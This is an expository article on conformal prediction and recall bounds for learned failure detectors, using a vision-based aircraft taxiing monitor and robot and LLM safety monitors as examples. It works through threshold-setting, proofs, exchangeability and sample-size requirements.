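# Recall guarantees for learned failure detectors: what they prove and what they assume

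## Failure detectors, recall and calibration data

A learned failure detector, or monitor, is a program that watches another system and raises an alarm when it predicts a failure. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, built one for a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along a runway. The steering system is TaxiNet. Boeing gave an early version of it to a Berkeley team for the tests in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). A neural network takes images from a camera on the right wing and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it points. A short handwritten rule then turns those estimates into a steering command. Boeing wanted the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Chakraborty and colleagues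 used a looser test, in which the system fails if the aircraft leaves the runway. On one of their runways, that means straying 10 metres to either side.

TaxiNet keeps the aircraft on the runway from most starting positions, but fails from some. In one simulated morning run, the network's estimate followed a painted strip at the side of the runway instead of the centreline, and the aircraft went off the edge. The run from the same starting position was safe at night, when the strip was too dark to see.

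The monitor is a second neural network. It receives the same camera image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that the aircraft is in a position from which TaxiNet will steer it off the runway. If the number is high enough, the image is flagged and a fallback takes over. In one version, the aircraft slows by 0.01 metres per second for every flagged image, until the images are no longer flagged or the aircraft stops.

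A recall bound is a proved lower limit on how often the alarm sounds when the aircraft really is on its way off the runway. Chakraborty and colleagues aimed to guarantee an alarm for at least 99.5% of failures, given certain assumptions about the data. The bound covers only failures, so it does not limit false alarms.

The bound also depends on how the labels define failure. The researchers labelled an image as a failure if it came from a position from which the aircraft would leave the runway within ten seconds, and they used another neural network to approximate the set of such positions. If the approximation leaves out a dangerous position, images from there count as safe and the bound does not cover them. Labelling images by whether TaxiNet's position estimate was badly wrong would have been simpler, but that label matched the real failures poorly, because the steering rule recovered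 from some large errors while some small ones grew until the aircraft left the runway.

### Counting misses and false alarms

Write $s(x)$ for the score that the monitor gives to an image $x$, and $t$ for the threshold. The monitor raises an alarm when $s(x) \ge t$. Suppose that it scores 1,000 images whose true labels are known, with these (invented) results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
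| Failure | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of true failures for which the monitor raises an alarm, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The miss rate, also called the false negative rate, is one minus recall: 10%. The false alarm rate is the share of safe situations that set off an alarm, 45 out of 900, or 5%. With $Y = 1$ marking a failure, recall is the conditional probability

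$$P\big(s(X) \ge t \mid Y = 1\big).$$

Recall depends only on the top row of the table and the false alarm rate only on the bottom row. Accuracy, the share of all 1,000 images that the monitor gets right, depends on both rows. It is 94.5% here, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would still score 90%. The share of alarms that are false is also different from the false alarm rate. It is 45 out of 135, or a third, because safe images are so much more common than failures.

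Lowering the threshold lets more images cross it, so the monitor might catch 98 of the 100 failures but also flag 180 of the 900 safe images. Recall rises to 98% and the false alarm rate to 20%. Raising the threshold does the reverse. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, measured this tradeoff on a public detector that looks for fire and smoke in camera images. Moving its threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 cut the false alarm rate from 2.4% to 0.7% but raised the miss rate from 4.3% to 17.3%. A second detector had a miss rate of 8.4% at 0.5, so the same threshold can give different miss rates on different detectors. Holding misses to 5% typically required a threshold of 0.277 for the first detector and 0.420 for the second.

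The trade-off between missed failures and false alarms depends on how well the scores separate failures from safe cases. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) describe the two extremes in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*. If every failure scores higher than every safe case, some threshold makes no errors. If failures and safe cases have the same distribution of scores, no threshold can tell them apart, and a monitor can catch almost every failure only by raising the alarm almost always. Real monitors fall in between. Calibration only sets the threshold, so reducing false alarms without missing more failures requires a better score.

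### Training, calibration and test data

Building and testing such a monitor takes three separate sets of labelled examples. Engineers fit the network's parameters on the training data. They use the calibration data, which they keep out of training, only to choose the threshold. They then measure the finished monitor's performance on the test data. For the runway monitor, Chakraborty and colleagues trained on 240,000 images from three runways in morning and night conditions, calibrated with 40,000 images from the same kinds of conditions, and tested on 120,000 evening images, with two further runways held back for testing. The resulting threshold was 0.019, far below the customary 0.5, and the monitor raises an alarm for any image that scores at or above it.

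The separation matters because a network tends to score its own training examples too well, having already adjusted to those particular failures. A threshold that catches 99.5% of them may catch a smaller share of new ones. Using the calibration set to choose a model also causes a problem. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives an exercise in which someone trains two models, keeps the one with the smaller error on the calibration set, and then calibrates on that same set. The standard guarantee no longer applies, even though neither model trained on the calibration examples.

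Measured recall describes one batch of test cases, while a recall bound concerns a failure that nobody has seen yet and follows from assumptions about how that failure relates to the calibration set. The first version of the runway work, *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023), measured recall and accuracy, and the 2024 paper added the proof of a recall bound.

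The examples in the calibration set also determine which error the theorem bounds. Calibrating on failures alone, which is called class-conditional calibration, bounds the miss rate. Many robot monitors are instead calibrated only on successful runs, which bounds the false alarm rate but not the miss rate. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), for example, sets the thresholds of a monitor for a two-armed robot entirely from normal runs, "with no access to failure data". *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), which studies robots that act on camera images and written instructions, includes a procedure that tests each candidate threshold against both calibration failures and calibration successes, and selects no threshold if none passes both tests. Readers therefore need to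 know which classes were in the calibration set to tell which error a monitor's "conformal guarantee" bounds. Failures are usually scarcer and more expensive to collect, which may be why so many designs do without them.

### Exchangeability

Machine learning researchers usually assume that examples are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. This means that the same process generates every example, and that once the process is known, no example provides information about any other. For example, drawing aircraft positions at random, with replacement, from one fixed list gives i.i.d. images.

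Recall bounds can rest on a weaker assumption, exchangeability. A sequence of examples $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ is exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution or, less formally, if every order is equally likely. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) illustrates this by writing each value on a tile and shaking the tiles in a bag. The sequence is exchangeable if someone who looks into the bag can't guess the original order any better than by drawing the tiles at random.

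Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, because its joint probability is a product and the order of the factors doesn't matter. But an exchangeable sequence need not be i.i.d. In an example from Shafer and Vovk, one coin lands heads 90% of the time and another lands tails 90% of the time. Someone picks one of them at random and tosses it twice. The probabilities are 0.41 for two heads, 0.41 for two tails, and 0.09 for each of the mixed results. The tosses are exchangeable because heads-then-tails is exactly as likely as tails-then-heads. They are not independent, because a first head raises the chance of a second from 50% to 0.41/0.5, or 82%.

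Consecutive camera frames from a drifting aircraft are not exchangeable. As the aircraft nears the edge, the scores might run 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, and the reverse order is much less likely. The proof of the bound requires a new failure's score to be equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores, but here the newest frame nearly always has the highest score. One remedy is to use each whole run as a single calibration example. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), whose monitor bounds false alarms, does this because the steps within a robot's run depend on one another.

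Dependence between test samples does not always invalidate the bound. Luo and colleagues consider a driver-warning system whose calibration set holds one snippet of traffic from each of many randomly chosen scenes. In use, a car passes through many similar snippets of a single scene. Each snippet, taken alone, is still exchangeable with the calibration set if the scene comes from the same pool. The bound then holds for each snippet, but misses can still cluster within a scene.

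A distribution shift is a difference between the process that produced the calibration data and the one the monitor meets in use. Paoletti (2025), in the Oxford lecture *Conformal prediction for reliable AI*, distinguishes two kinds. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the link from input to outcome stays the same. For the taxiing aircraft, this would happen if more of the images were taken in the evening but a given image still led to the same result. In concept drift, the link itself changes. If a tyre is worn, for example, an image that used to precede a safe run might now precede a departure from the runway. Either kind breaks exchangeability, and Paoletti's slides describe such violations as "more frequent than not". *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behaviour among the ordinary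 causes of shift.

Luo and colleagues point out that a threshold set on failures alone keeps its bound when failures become more or less common but still look the same, because the calculation doesn't use the number of safe examples.

### Where the method came from

Conformal prediction sets thresholds from the ranks of calibration scores, with an error bound that holds for any model. Angelopoulos and colleagues trace it to a 1998 paper by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik and a 1999 paper by Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders, and note related work in statistics from the 1940s. In 2002 Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the split version, which keeps calibration data separate from training data. Most monitors now use this version. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer published the first book on the subject in 2005.

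In its basic form, the method outputs a set of possible labels that contains the true one with, say, 95% probability. This is the wrong guarantee for a monitor, because a program can meet it and still miss every failure. If one situation in a hundred is a failure, a program that always answers "safe" is right 99% of the time. Calibrating separately within each category fixes this. Vovk and colleagues published this version in 2003 under the name "Mondrian". When the categories are the labels themselves, the user can control the counterparts of the false positive and false negative rates separately, a use that Vovk stressed in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012). Luo and colleagues adapted per-category calibration to warning systems, and the runway monitor uses it too.

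A similar method comes from Neyman-Pearson classification, which borrows from hypothesis testing the idea of fixing the rate of one kind of error and then trying to reduce the other. Sandireddy compares the conformal rule with an algorithm of this type by Tong, Feng and Li. Both set the threshold at a chosen rank among the held-out scores of a single class. The conformal bound holds on average over possible calibration sets. Tong and colleagues choose the rank more cautiously so that the bound holds with high probability for the particular calibration set used, which requires more data.

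### Three views of the bound's worth

Researchers who accept this mathematics can still disagree about how useful a recall bound is to someone deploying a monitor. Luo and colleagues treat it as a usable safety assurance that requires only a few dozen recorded failures and is better than no guarantee where stronger theorems do not apply. A more cautious view is that the guarantee holds only under conditions like those of the calibration set. Chakraborty and colleagues took this view of their own monitor when they warned against expecting the guarantee to hold precisely on new runways. A third view is that the guarantee can be extended to changed conditions, for instance by a method that Paoletti presents, which reweights the calibration examples as though they had come from the new setting.

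## How a recall bound is proved

All three views start from the same theorem, and its proof needs little more than counting.

### Setting the threshold

The procedure takes a trained monitor, a target miss rate $\alpha$ and $n$ calibration failures. The monitor scores each failure. The engineer then computes

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number, and sets the threshold $t$ at the $k$-th highest of the $n$ scores. At least $k$ of the calibration failures then score at or above $t$ and set off the alarm.

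Suppose $\alpha$ is 20% and nine calibration failures have the (invented) scores 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.74, 0.62, 0.41 and 0.15. Then $k = \lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$, and the threshold is the eighth-highest score, 0.41. The monitor would miss only the calibration failure that scored 0.15.

The $n+1$ in the formula makes the rule slightly stricter than catching a share $1-\alpha$ of the calibration failures. With 20 calibration failures and a target miss rate of 5%, a threshold that catches 19 of them has 95% recall on the calibration set, but it catches a new failure with a probability of only 19/21, or 90.5%. The formula requires the threshold to catch all 20, which raises that probability to 20/21, or 95.2%. The correction is needed because the engineer fitted the threshold to the calibration failures and not to the new one.

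When the number of failures $n$ is below $1/\alpha - 1$, $k$ is larger than $n$. No calibration score is then low enough to serve as the threshold, so the monitor has to raise the alarm every time. A usable threshold therefore takes at least 19 failures for a 5% miss rate, 99 for 1%, and 199 for the 0.5% that Chakraborty and colleagues wanted on the runway. With 19 to 38 failures and a 5% target, the threshold is the lowest calibration score, so one failure that looks unusually safe can lower it and cause many more false alarms. With 39 failures, the engineer can use the second-lowest score instead.

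### The rank argument

When a new failure arrives, we rank its score together with the $n$ calibration scores, from 1 for the highest to $n+1$ for the lowest, assuming for now that no two scores are equal. If the $n+1$ failures are exchangeable, every ordering of them is equally likely, so the new failure has a $1/(n+1)$ chance of taking each rank.

The alarm sounds exactly when the new failure's rank is $k$ or better. To see this, call its rank $r$, so that $r-1$ calibration scores lie above it. If $r \le k$, at most $k-1$ calibration scores lie above it. The $k$-th highest, which is the threshold, must then lie below it, and the alarm sounds. If $r > k$, at least $k$ calibration scores lie above it, including the threshold, and the monitor stays silent. So $k$ of the $n+1$ equally likely ranks produce an alarm:

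$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

In the example with nine calibration failures, the monitor misses a new failure only if the new failure's score is among the two lowest of the ten, which has a 20% probability.

The bound still holds when scores are tied, because the monitor also raises an alarm when a score equals the threshold, so ties can only add alarms. Without ties, the probability of an alarm exceeds the target $1-\alpha$ by less than $1/(n+1)$, the probability of any single rank.

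The proof does not depend on how good the network is, so even random scores satisfy the bound. But when Luo and colleagues tried random scores, the false alarm rate was at least 90%.

The proof requires the failures to be exchangeable with one another, but engineers usually start with a mixed set of failures and safe cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that it is enough for the whole set to be exchangeable. Shuffling the failures among the positions they occupy gives another ordering of the full sequence, with failures in the same positions. Since every ordering of the full sequence is equally likely, every ordering of the failures is too.

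They also show that conformal prediction is a hypothesis test in disguise. For a monitor, the hypothesis is that the new case is a failure like the ones in the calibration set. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration failures that score no higher than the new case}}{n+1},$$

and the monitor stays silent only when $p \le \alpha$. In other words, the default is an alarm, and a case escapes it only by scoring lower than nearly all known failures.

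### From coverage to recall

Theorems about conformal prediction usually concern coverage, the probability that a set of possible labels contains the true one. Chakraborty and colleagues connect coverage to recall in a lemma they call "conformalized recall".

Their network outputs $\sigma(I)$ for an image $I$. They give each calibration failure a nonconformity score of $1-\sigma(I)$, which is high when the network rates a failure as safe. They sort these scores from lowest to highest, take the $k$-th as $\hat q$, and raise the alarm when $\sigma(I) \ge 1-\hat q$. This is the same rule as before with each score subtracted from 1, so their $\hat q$ of 0.981 corresponds to the runway monitor's threshold of 0.019.

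Let $\hat C(I)$ be the conformal set of labels, and let $Y=1$ mark a failure. Class-conditional calibration gives

$$P\big(Y \in \hat C(I) \mid Y = 1\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The lemma then rewrites recall as the conditional probability $P(\text{alarm} \mid Y=1)$.

The prediction set always contains exactly one label, "failure" if the alarm sounds and "safe" if it does not. When the image is a failure, the set therefore contains the true label exactly when the alarm sounds. Coverage of the failure class is the same probability as recall, so a lower bound on one is a lower bound on the other.

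Chakraborty and colleagues also work backwards from a threshold to a guarantee, and report that the customary threshold of 0.5 would correspond to a recall guarantee of 98.25%. Strictly, the theorem does not cover this use, because it requires the engineer to fix $\alpha$ before looking at the calibration scores, but with 40,000 calibration images the difference should be small.

### The fewest failures that will do

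Luo and colleagues prove a version of the bound that differs in how it rounds. Their algorithm computes the new case's rank among the calibration failures, breaking ties at random, and raises the alarm if the rank divided by $n+1$ is at most $1-\varepsilon$. Their Proposition 1 is that the miss rate is then at most

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1}{1+n}.$$

The second term arises because the alarm covers $\lfloor (1-\varepsilon)(n+1) \rfloor$ of the $n+1$ ranks, and rounding down can lose almost one rank, or $1/(n+1)$ of the total. To reach a target miss rate of $\varepsilon^*$, Luo and colleagues run the algorithm with $\varepsilon = \varepsilon^* - 1/(1+n)$. This produces the same alarms as the rule with $k$, except when $(n+1)(1-\varepsilon^*)$ is already a whole number, in which case the alarm covers one more rank. With 19 failures and a 5% target, for example, the rule with $k$ gives a usable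 threshold, but the algorithm raises the alarm every time until it has a twentieth failure. They recommend using somewhat more than the minimum, about $1.5/\varepsilon^* - 1$ failures, or 29 for a 5% target.

Their Proposition 2 concerns what happens with fewer. If a warning rule uses only the order of the scores and guarantees a miss rate of at most $\varepsilon$, its false alarm rate is at least

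$$1-(1+n)\varepsilon.$$

The proof considers rules that follow a fixed function of the new case's rank among the $n$ calibration failures with probability $\gamma$, and otherwise raise the alarm. Unless the function always gives an alarm, it gives none for at least one rank. A new failure lands on that rank with probability $1/(1+n)$, so the miss rate is at least $\gamma/(1+n)$. Keeping the miss rate at or below the target $\varepsilon$ therefore requires $\gamma$ to be at most $(1+n)\varepsilon$. The rest of the time, the alarm sounds for safe cases too. With nine calibration failures and a 5% target, $\gamma$ is at most 50%, and the best available rule is to toss a coin, raise the alarm on heads, and on tails raise it unless the new case scores below all nine.

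The proof covers only rules based on order, and Luo and colleagues conjecture that the result holds for all rules. A short argument supports the conjecture, provided that the miss rate guarantee has to hold for every exchangeable sequence of failures. Suppose that exactly one of $n+1$ failures, in a random position, has a score drawn from the distribution for safe cases. This sequence is exchangeable, so the guarantee must cover it. With probability $1/(n+1)$, that failure is the new one. No rule can then distinguish it from a safe case, so the monitor misses it as often as it stays silent on safe cases. The miss rate is therefore at least $(1-\text{false alarm rate})/(n+1)$, which rearranges to the same bound. A sample of nine failures, for example, is too small to exclude the possibility that one failure in ten looks just like a safe case.

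Once $n$ reaches $1/\varepsilon - 1$, the proposition's lower bound on false alarms falls to zero. The proposition does not imply that false alarms will be rare with 20 or 30 failures.

### What the probability ranges over

The probability in the rank argument is taken over the random draws of both the calibration set and the new failure. If 1,000 engineers each collect their own 19 failures, set a threshold with a 5% target miss rate, and then test their monitor on one new failure of their own, about 50 of the monitors will miss. This guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all the engineers. Each engineer's threshold catches a fixed share of all future failures, which may be above or below 95%.

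The difference appears with just two new failures. Suppose all the failures are independent and the threshold is the lowest of 19 calibration scores. The monitor misses both new failures only if their scores are the two lowest of the 21, which has a probability of 1 in 210, or 0.48%. Two unrelated 5% risks would coincide only 0.25% of the time. After one miss, the probability of missing the next failure rises from 5% to 9.5%, because the first miss is evidence that this engineer's threshold is too high.

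For independent failures with continuous scores, the recall that an engineer ends up with has an exact distribution. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, use it as the reference point for their study of less tidy data. Conditional on the calibration set,

$$\text{recall} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k).$$

We can derive the distribution of recall by replacing each calibration failure's score with the share of all failures that score higher. For continuous scores, these shares are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The threshold is the $k$-th highest score, so its recall is the $k$-th smallest of $n$ uniform numbers, which has a beta distribution. Its mean is $k/(n+1)$, the same as in the rank argument.

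With $n = 19$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is 19 and recall follows Beta(19, 1). The probability that recall falls below $r$ is $r^{19}$, which is the probability that all 19 calibration failures come from the top-scoring fraction $r$ of all failures. For $r = 0.9$, this probability is 13.5%. With $n = 99$ and the same $\alpha$, $k$ is 95 and recall follows Beta(95, 5).

| Calibration failures | Threshold | Average recall | Chance that recall is below 95% | Below 90% | Below 85% |
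|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Lowest score | 95% | 37.7% | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| 99 | Fifth-lowest score | 95% | 44.5% | 2.5% | 0.05% |

Going from 19 to 99 failures does not change average recall, but it makes recall far below 95% much less likely. Recall below 95% is no rarer overall, because the rule is designed to give an average of 95% and about half of the thresholds will fall a little short. Ramos and colleagues describe a similar case with 30 calibration examples and a 90% target, in which the realised figure is below 85% about 15% of the time and below 80% about 4% of the time. The spread shrinks with the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many failures.

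The beta distribution depends on independence, and exchangeability alone is not enough. In an extreme case, we shuffle $n+1$ cards marked with known scores and deal $n$ of them as the calibration set. The last card is exchangeable with the rest, so the average guarantee holds. But the other cards determine the last one, so given the calibration set, the probability of an alarm is either 0 or 1. Ramos and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Marques F. that recovers the beta distribution without independence if a long run of test cases is jointly exchangeable with the calibration set. This condition is stronger than the case-by-case exchangeability that Luo and colleagues assume.

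Measured recall also varies because a test batch is finite. According to *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022), recall measured on a test batch follows a beta-binomial distribution, which combines the randomness of the calibration and test samples. With 99 calibration failures and 100 test failures, its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points. A measured recall of 92% would therefore be unremarkable for a monitor with a valid 95% bound, and a measured 98% would not prove that the threshold is good.

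### Averages of other losses

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and three co-authors introduced in 2022, extends the average guarantee from misses to any bounded loss that can only fall as the threshold becomes more cautious. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply it to large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots. Their monitor receives a safety score at each step of the model's output and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. It misses an unsafe output if the score never does. For a loss between 0 and 1, the engineer picks the least cautious threshold that satisfies

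$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,(\text{average loss on the calibration set}) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

This amounts to adding one imaginary example with the worst possible loss and requiring the average loss to stay within the target. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and the monitor misses $m$ of the $n$ calibration failures, the condition becomes $(m+1)/(n+1) \le \alpha$. This is equivalent to requiring alarms on at least $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ of the calibration failures, so conformal risk control with this loss is the same as the rank rule.

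It becomes useful when the loss is a fraction. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a monitor for LLM agents that schedule machine maintenance, tested on turbofan engine data. The monitor checks predictions of an engine's remaining life and refers implausible ones to a person. It makes a prediction for each window of 30 operating cycles, and consecutive windows share 29 cycles, so the windows are far from exchangeable. When the researchers calibrated on single windows with a 5% target, the monitor referred 14% of the normal windows in one dataset. They then treated each engine's whole history as one example and defined the loss as the share of its windows that the monitor refers. With this change, the guarantee holds on average across engines.

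That monitor controls false alarms. A 5% target again requires at least 19 examples, but with fewer than 19 engine histories the rule has to switch the alarm off, whereas a rule that controls misses has to leave it on when there are fewer than 19 failures.

### Guarantees with high confidence

A company that deploys a single monitor may care less about the average recall over hypothetical calibration sets than about the recall of its own threshold. It would want a guarantee that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set, the threshold has a recall of at least $1-\alpha$.

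If failures are independent, the engineer can use the beta distribution to choose $k$, increasing it until the probability that Beta$(k, n+1-k)$ falls below $1-\alpha$ is at most $\delta$. With 99 failures and both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ at 5%, $k$ rises from 95 to 98, so the threshold moves from the fifth-lowest score to the second-lowest. The probability that recall is below 95% drops from 44.5% to 3.9%. Average recall rises to 98%, but the lower threshold may cause more false alarms. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe this as running the ordinary method with a stricter $\alpha$, and Tong, Feng and Li use the same calculation to choose the rank in their Neyman-Pearson rule. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) instead solves for the size of the calibration set that a chosen confidence level requires.

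Two methods from 2021 provide the same kind of guarantee for other losses. In risk-controlling prediction sets, by Bates and colleagues, the engineer computes an upper confidence bound on the loss at each candidate threshold and picks the least cautious threshold whose bound is within the target. Learn then Test, by Angelopoulos and colleagues, separately tests the hypothesis that each candidate threshold is unsafe and corrects for the number of tests. It can therefore handle errors that do not consistently rise or fall as the threshold increases, and control several errors at once.

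Schirmer and colleagues recommend the high-confidence version when a single violation would have serious consequences and calibration data is plentiful. But in their test on solutions to maths problems, the average version caught more of the wrong answers when both versions were set to the same false alarm target.

Engineers can also test a detector whose threshold they fixed beforehand. A detector with recall $r$ catches all of $n$ independent failures with probability $r^n$. A detector with 95% recall would therefore catch 30 out of 30 failures 21.5% of the time, so that result does not show 95% recall with 95% confidence. It shows only about 90.5% recall, because a detector with that recall would catch all 30 just 5% of the time. Catching 59 out of 59 is enough to show 95% recall, because $0.95^{59}$ is 4.8%, while 58 out of 58 falls just short. If the detector misses one failure, the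 test needs 93 failures in total, and if it misses two, the test needs 124.

Luo and colleagues introduce their method by pointing out that 30 successes cannot establish a 5% miss rate for a fixed detector, then showing that 30 failures are enough to calibrate one. Both are true, but calibration does not extract more information from the 30 failures. If the threshold is the lowest of the 30 scores, the average miss rate is 1/31, or 3.2%, and the probability that recall is below 95% is $0.95^{30}$, the same 21.5%. The conformal guarantee needs less data because it is a weaker claim about the particular threshold chosen.

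### Does high confidence need $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples?

Luo and colleagues put the difference in cost much higher. They argue that a conformal guarantee takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ failures and a high-confidence guarantee on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$. Their calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an observed average is likely to stray from the true one, and arrives at

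$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, the formula requires 600 failures, even if the detector misses none of them. The exact number in that case is 59, the smallest $n$ for which $(1-\varepsilon)^n \le \delta$. For a 1% miss rate, the formula gives 14,979 and the exact number is 299. The exact number is roughly $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$, so it grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, as it does for the conformal guarantee.

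They describe the Hoeffding bound as the tightest possible up to constants, but the zero-miss case is a counterexample. Hoeffding's inequality allows for as much random variation as a miss rate of 50% would produce, and a miss rate near 5% varies far less. Better general bounds account for this smaller variation. For example, the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound that Schirmer and colleagues use also needs only 59 failures when there are no misses.

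Luo and colleagues add that tuning a threshold should take at least as many failures as testing a fixed one. In the zero-miss case, both take the same number. If the threshold is set at the lowest of 59 calibration scores, the probability that recall is below 95% is 4.8%, the same as for the fixed detector.

Moving from an average guarantee to 95% confidence therefore raises the minimum number of failures from 19 to 59, or from 99 to 299 for a 1% miss rate. This roughly threefold increase (since $\ln 20 \approx 3$) matters to a team that has to crash or drop something to record each failure. The larger advantage of the conformal guarantee is that it assumes only exchangeability, while the high-confidence guarantees here assume independent failures.

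The table gives the smallest number of failures for a 5% miss rate and, where it applies, 95% confidence.

| Method | Assumption | Failures needed | What the guarantee states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank rule with $k$ | The new failure is exchangeable with the calibration failures | 19 | Over random calibration sets and new failures, a failure sets off the alarm with probability at least 95%. |
| Proposition 1 of Luo and colleagues | Same | 20 | Over random calibration sets and new failures, the probability of a miss is at most $\varepsilon + 1/(1+n)$. |
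| Conformal risk control | Same, and the loss can only fall as the threshold becomes more cautious | 19 | Averaged over calibration sets, the expected loss (here the miss rate) is at most 5%. |
| Rank rule with a larger $k$ | Independent failures from one process | 59 | With probability at least 95% over calibration sets, the chosen threshold has a recall of at least 95%. |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets | Same, and the loss can only fall as the threshold becomes more cautious | 59 with the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound, 600 with Hoeffding's inequality | With probability at least 95% over calibration sets, the chosen threshold has an expected loss of at most 5%. |
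| Learn then Test | Independent failures from one process, candidate thresholds fixed beforehand | 59 or more, depending on the correction for multiple tests | With probability at least 95% over calibration sets, every threshold that passes has an expected loss of at most 5%. |
| Exact binomial test | Independent failures from one process, detector and threshold fixed beforehand | 59 with no misses, 93 with one | A detector with a recall of 95% or less would do this well at most 5% of the time. |

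## The case for treating a recall bound as a safety assurance

Engineers can prove some machines safe from a description of how their parts work. Luo and colleagues argue that nobody can do this for robots with learned components, so any assurance has to come from data. Older methods of fault detection don't help much. Redundancy requires extra hardware. Comparing a robot with a model of its dynamics requires a very accurate model, which is hard to get. Plausibility checks miss any fault that leaves the system in a physically possible state. They would probably have missed TaxiNet's error in the morning run, since an aircraft could well have been where the network placed it.

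Sometimes it is hard to write down what counts as unsafe. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a surgical robot that has to handle soft tissue gently and a drone flying near people, who differ in how fast they will let it fly. But a person can watch a robot and stop it when its behaviour looks unsafe, and each stop can be used as a failure for calibration. The resulting bound covers whatever that person would have flagged.

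The usual practice is to train a classifier, plot its misses against its false alarms, and pick a threshold that looks good on the plot. Conformal calibration can use the same classifier and the same labelled failures, and changes only how the engineer picks the threshold. The resulting recall bound holds for any classifier. Supporters of this view need not believe that the bound makes a monitor good. A weak monitor raises too many alarms after calibration, but its users will notice that, whereas with a threshold picked from the plot it may miss failures that nobody notices until something breaks.

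### Too few failures

The case is strongest where failures are scarce. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), the monitors for a physical robot had at most 11 failures to learn from in a stove task and 14 in a cup task. Each recording included only about two seconds after the failure began, because the operator stopped failing attempts early. *FailBench* (2026), a collection of robot videos for testing programs that judge whether a task succeeded, describes real failures as "the expensive ones to obtain". Labelling them is cheap by comparison. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, an AI model labelled failed episodes from video for about one cent each.

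Many teams calibrate on successes alone, which leaves recall without a bound. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* explains this choice by saying that frequent false alarms make a system impractical to use. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* argues instead that recall matters more where a single failure could injure someone or damage costly equipment. It lists four earlier robot failure detectors, all of which guarantee only the false alarm rate.

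With only about a dozen failures, a team may have no useful alternative to an average guarantee, and even that bound is modest. By the rank rule, 11 failures allow a target miss rate of 1/12, or 8.3%, and 14 allow 1/15, or 6.7%. A high-confidence guarantee from the same data would be much weaker. If 11 failures are independent and the threshold is their lowest score, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence only that recall is at least 76%, because $0.76^{11}$ is about 5%.

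The same few failures may also have to train the monitor, although calibration normally requires separate examples. Feldman and colleagues found a way to use each failure for both. Their monitor scores a new state by its distance from the nearest recorded failure minus its distance from the nearest recorded safe state, so a low score signals danger. To calibrate, they score each recorded failure the same way, using its distance from the nearest other failure, and take the $k$-th lowest score as the threshold. An exact conformal calculation would also include the new state among the possible neighbours of each old failure. Leaving it out can only raise the old failures' scores, and therefore the threshold. A higher threshold can only add alarms, so the bound on misses still holds.

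With 25 failures, their method allows targets down to 1/26, or 3.8%. For comparison, they calibrated standard classifiers, which required holding 10 of the 25 failures out of training and so limited targets to 1/11, or 9.1%, and above. The nearest-neighbour monitor separated safe from unsafe flights about as well as a random forest and better than the other classifiers.

### What the assumption permits

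Luo and colleagues call exchangeability "a strong assumption", but defend it as weaker than independence. In their driving example, snippets from one scene depend on one another, but the bound holds for each snippet. They argue that this is enough for an individual driver, who is unlikely to have more than one collision, though a company with a large fleet may also care whether misses cluster. But if the drive is in a city missing from the calibration scenes, the bound may fail even for a single snippet.

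The frames within a run also depend on one another. Feldman and colleagues avoid this problem by ending each run at its first unsafe state and calibrating only on those final states, one from each failed run. The final state of a new failed run is exchangeable with them, whatever came before it. A monitor that stays silent for the whole run also stays silent at the end, so

$$P(\text{no alarm during the run} \mid \text{failure}) \le P(\text{no alarm at the final state} \mid \text{failure}) \le \alpha.$$

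The drawback is that the alarm may sound only at the final state, so it is useful only if the person labelling the runs stops each one before the damage is done.

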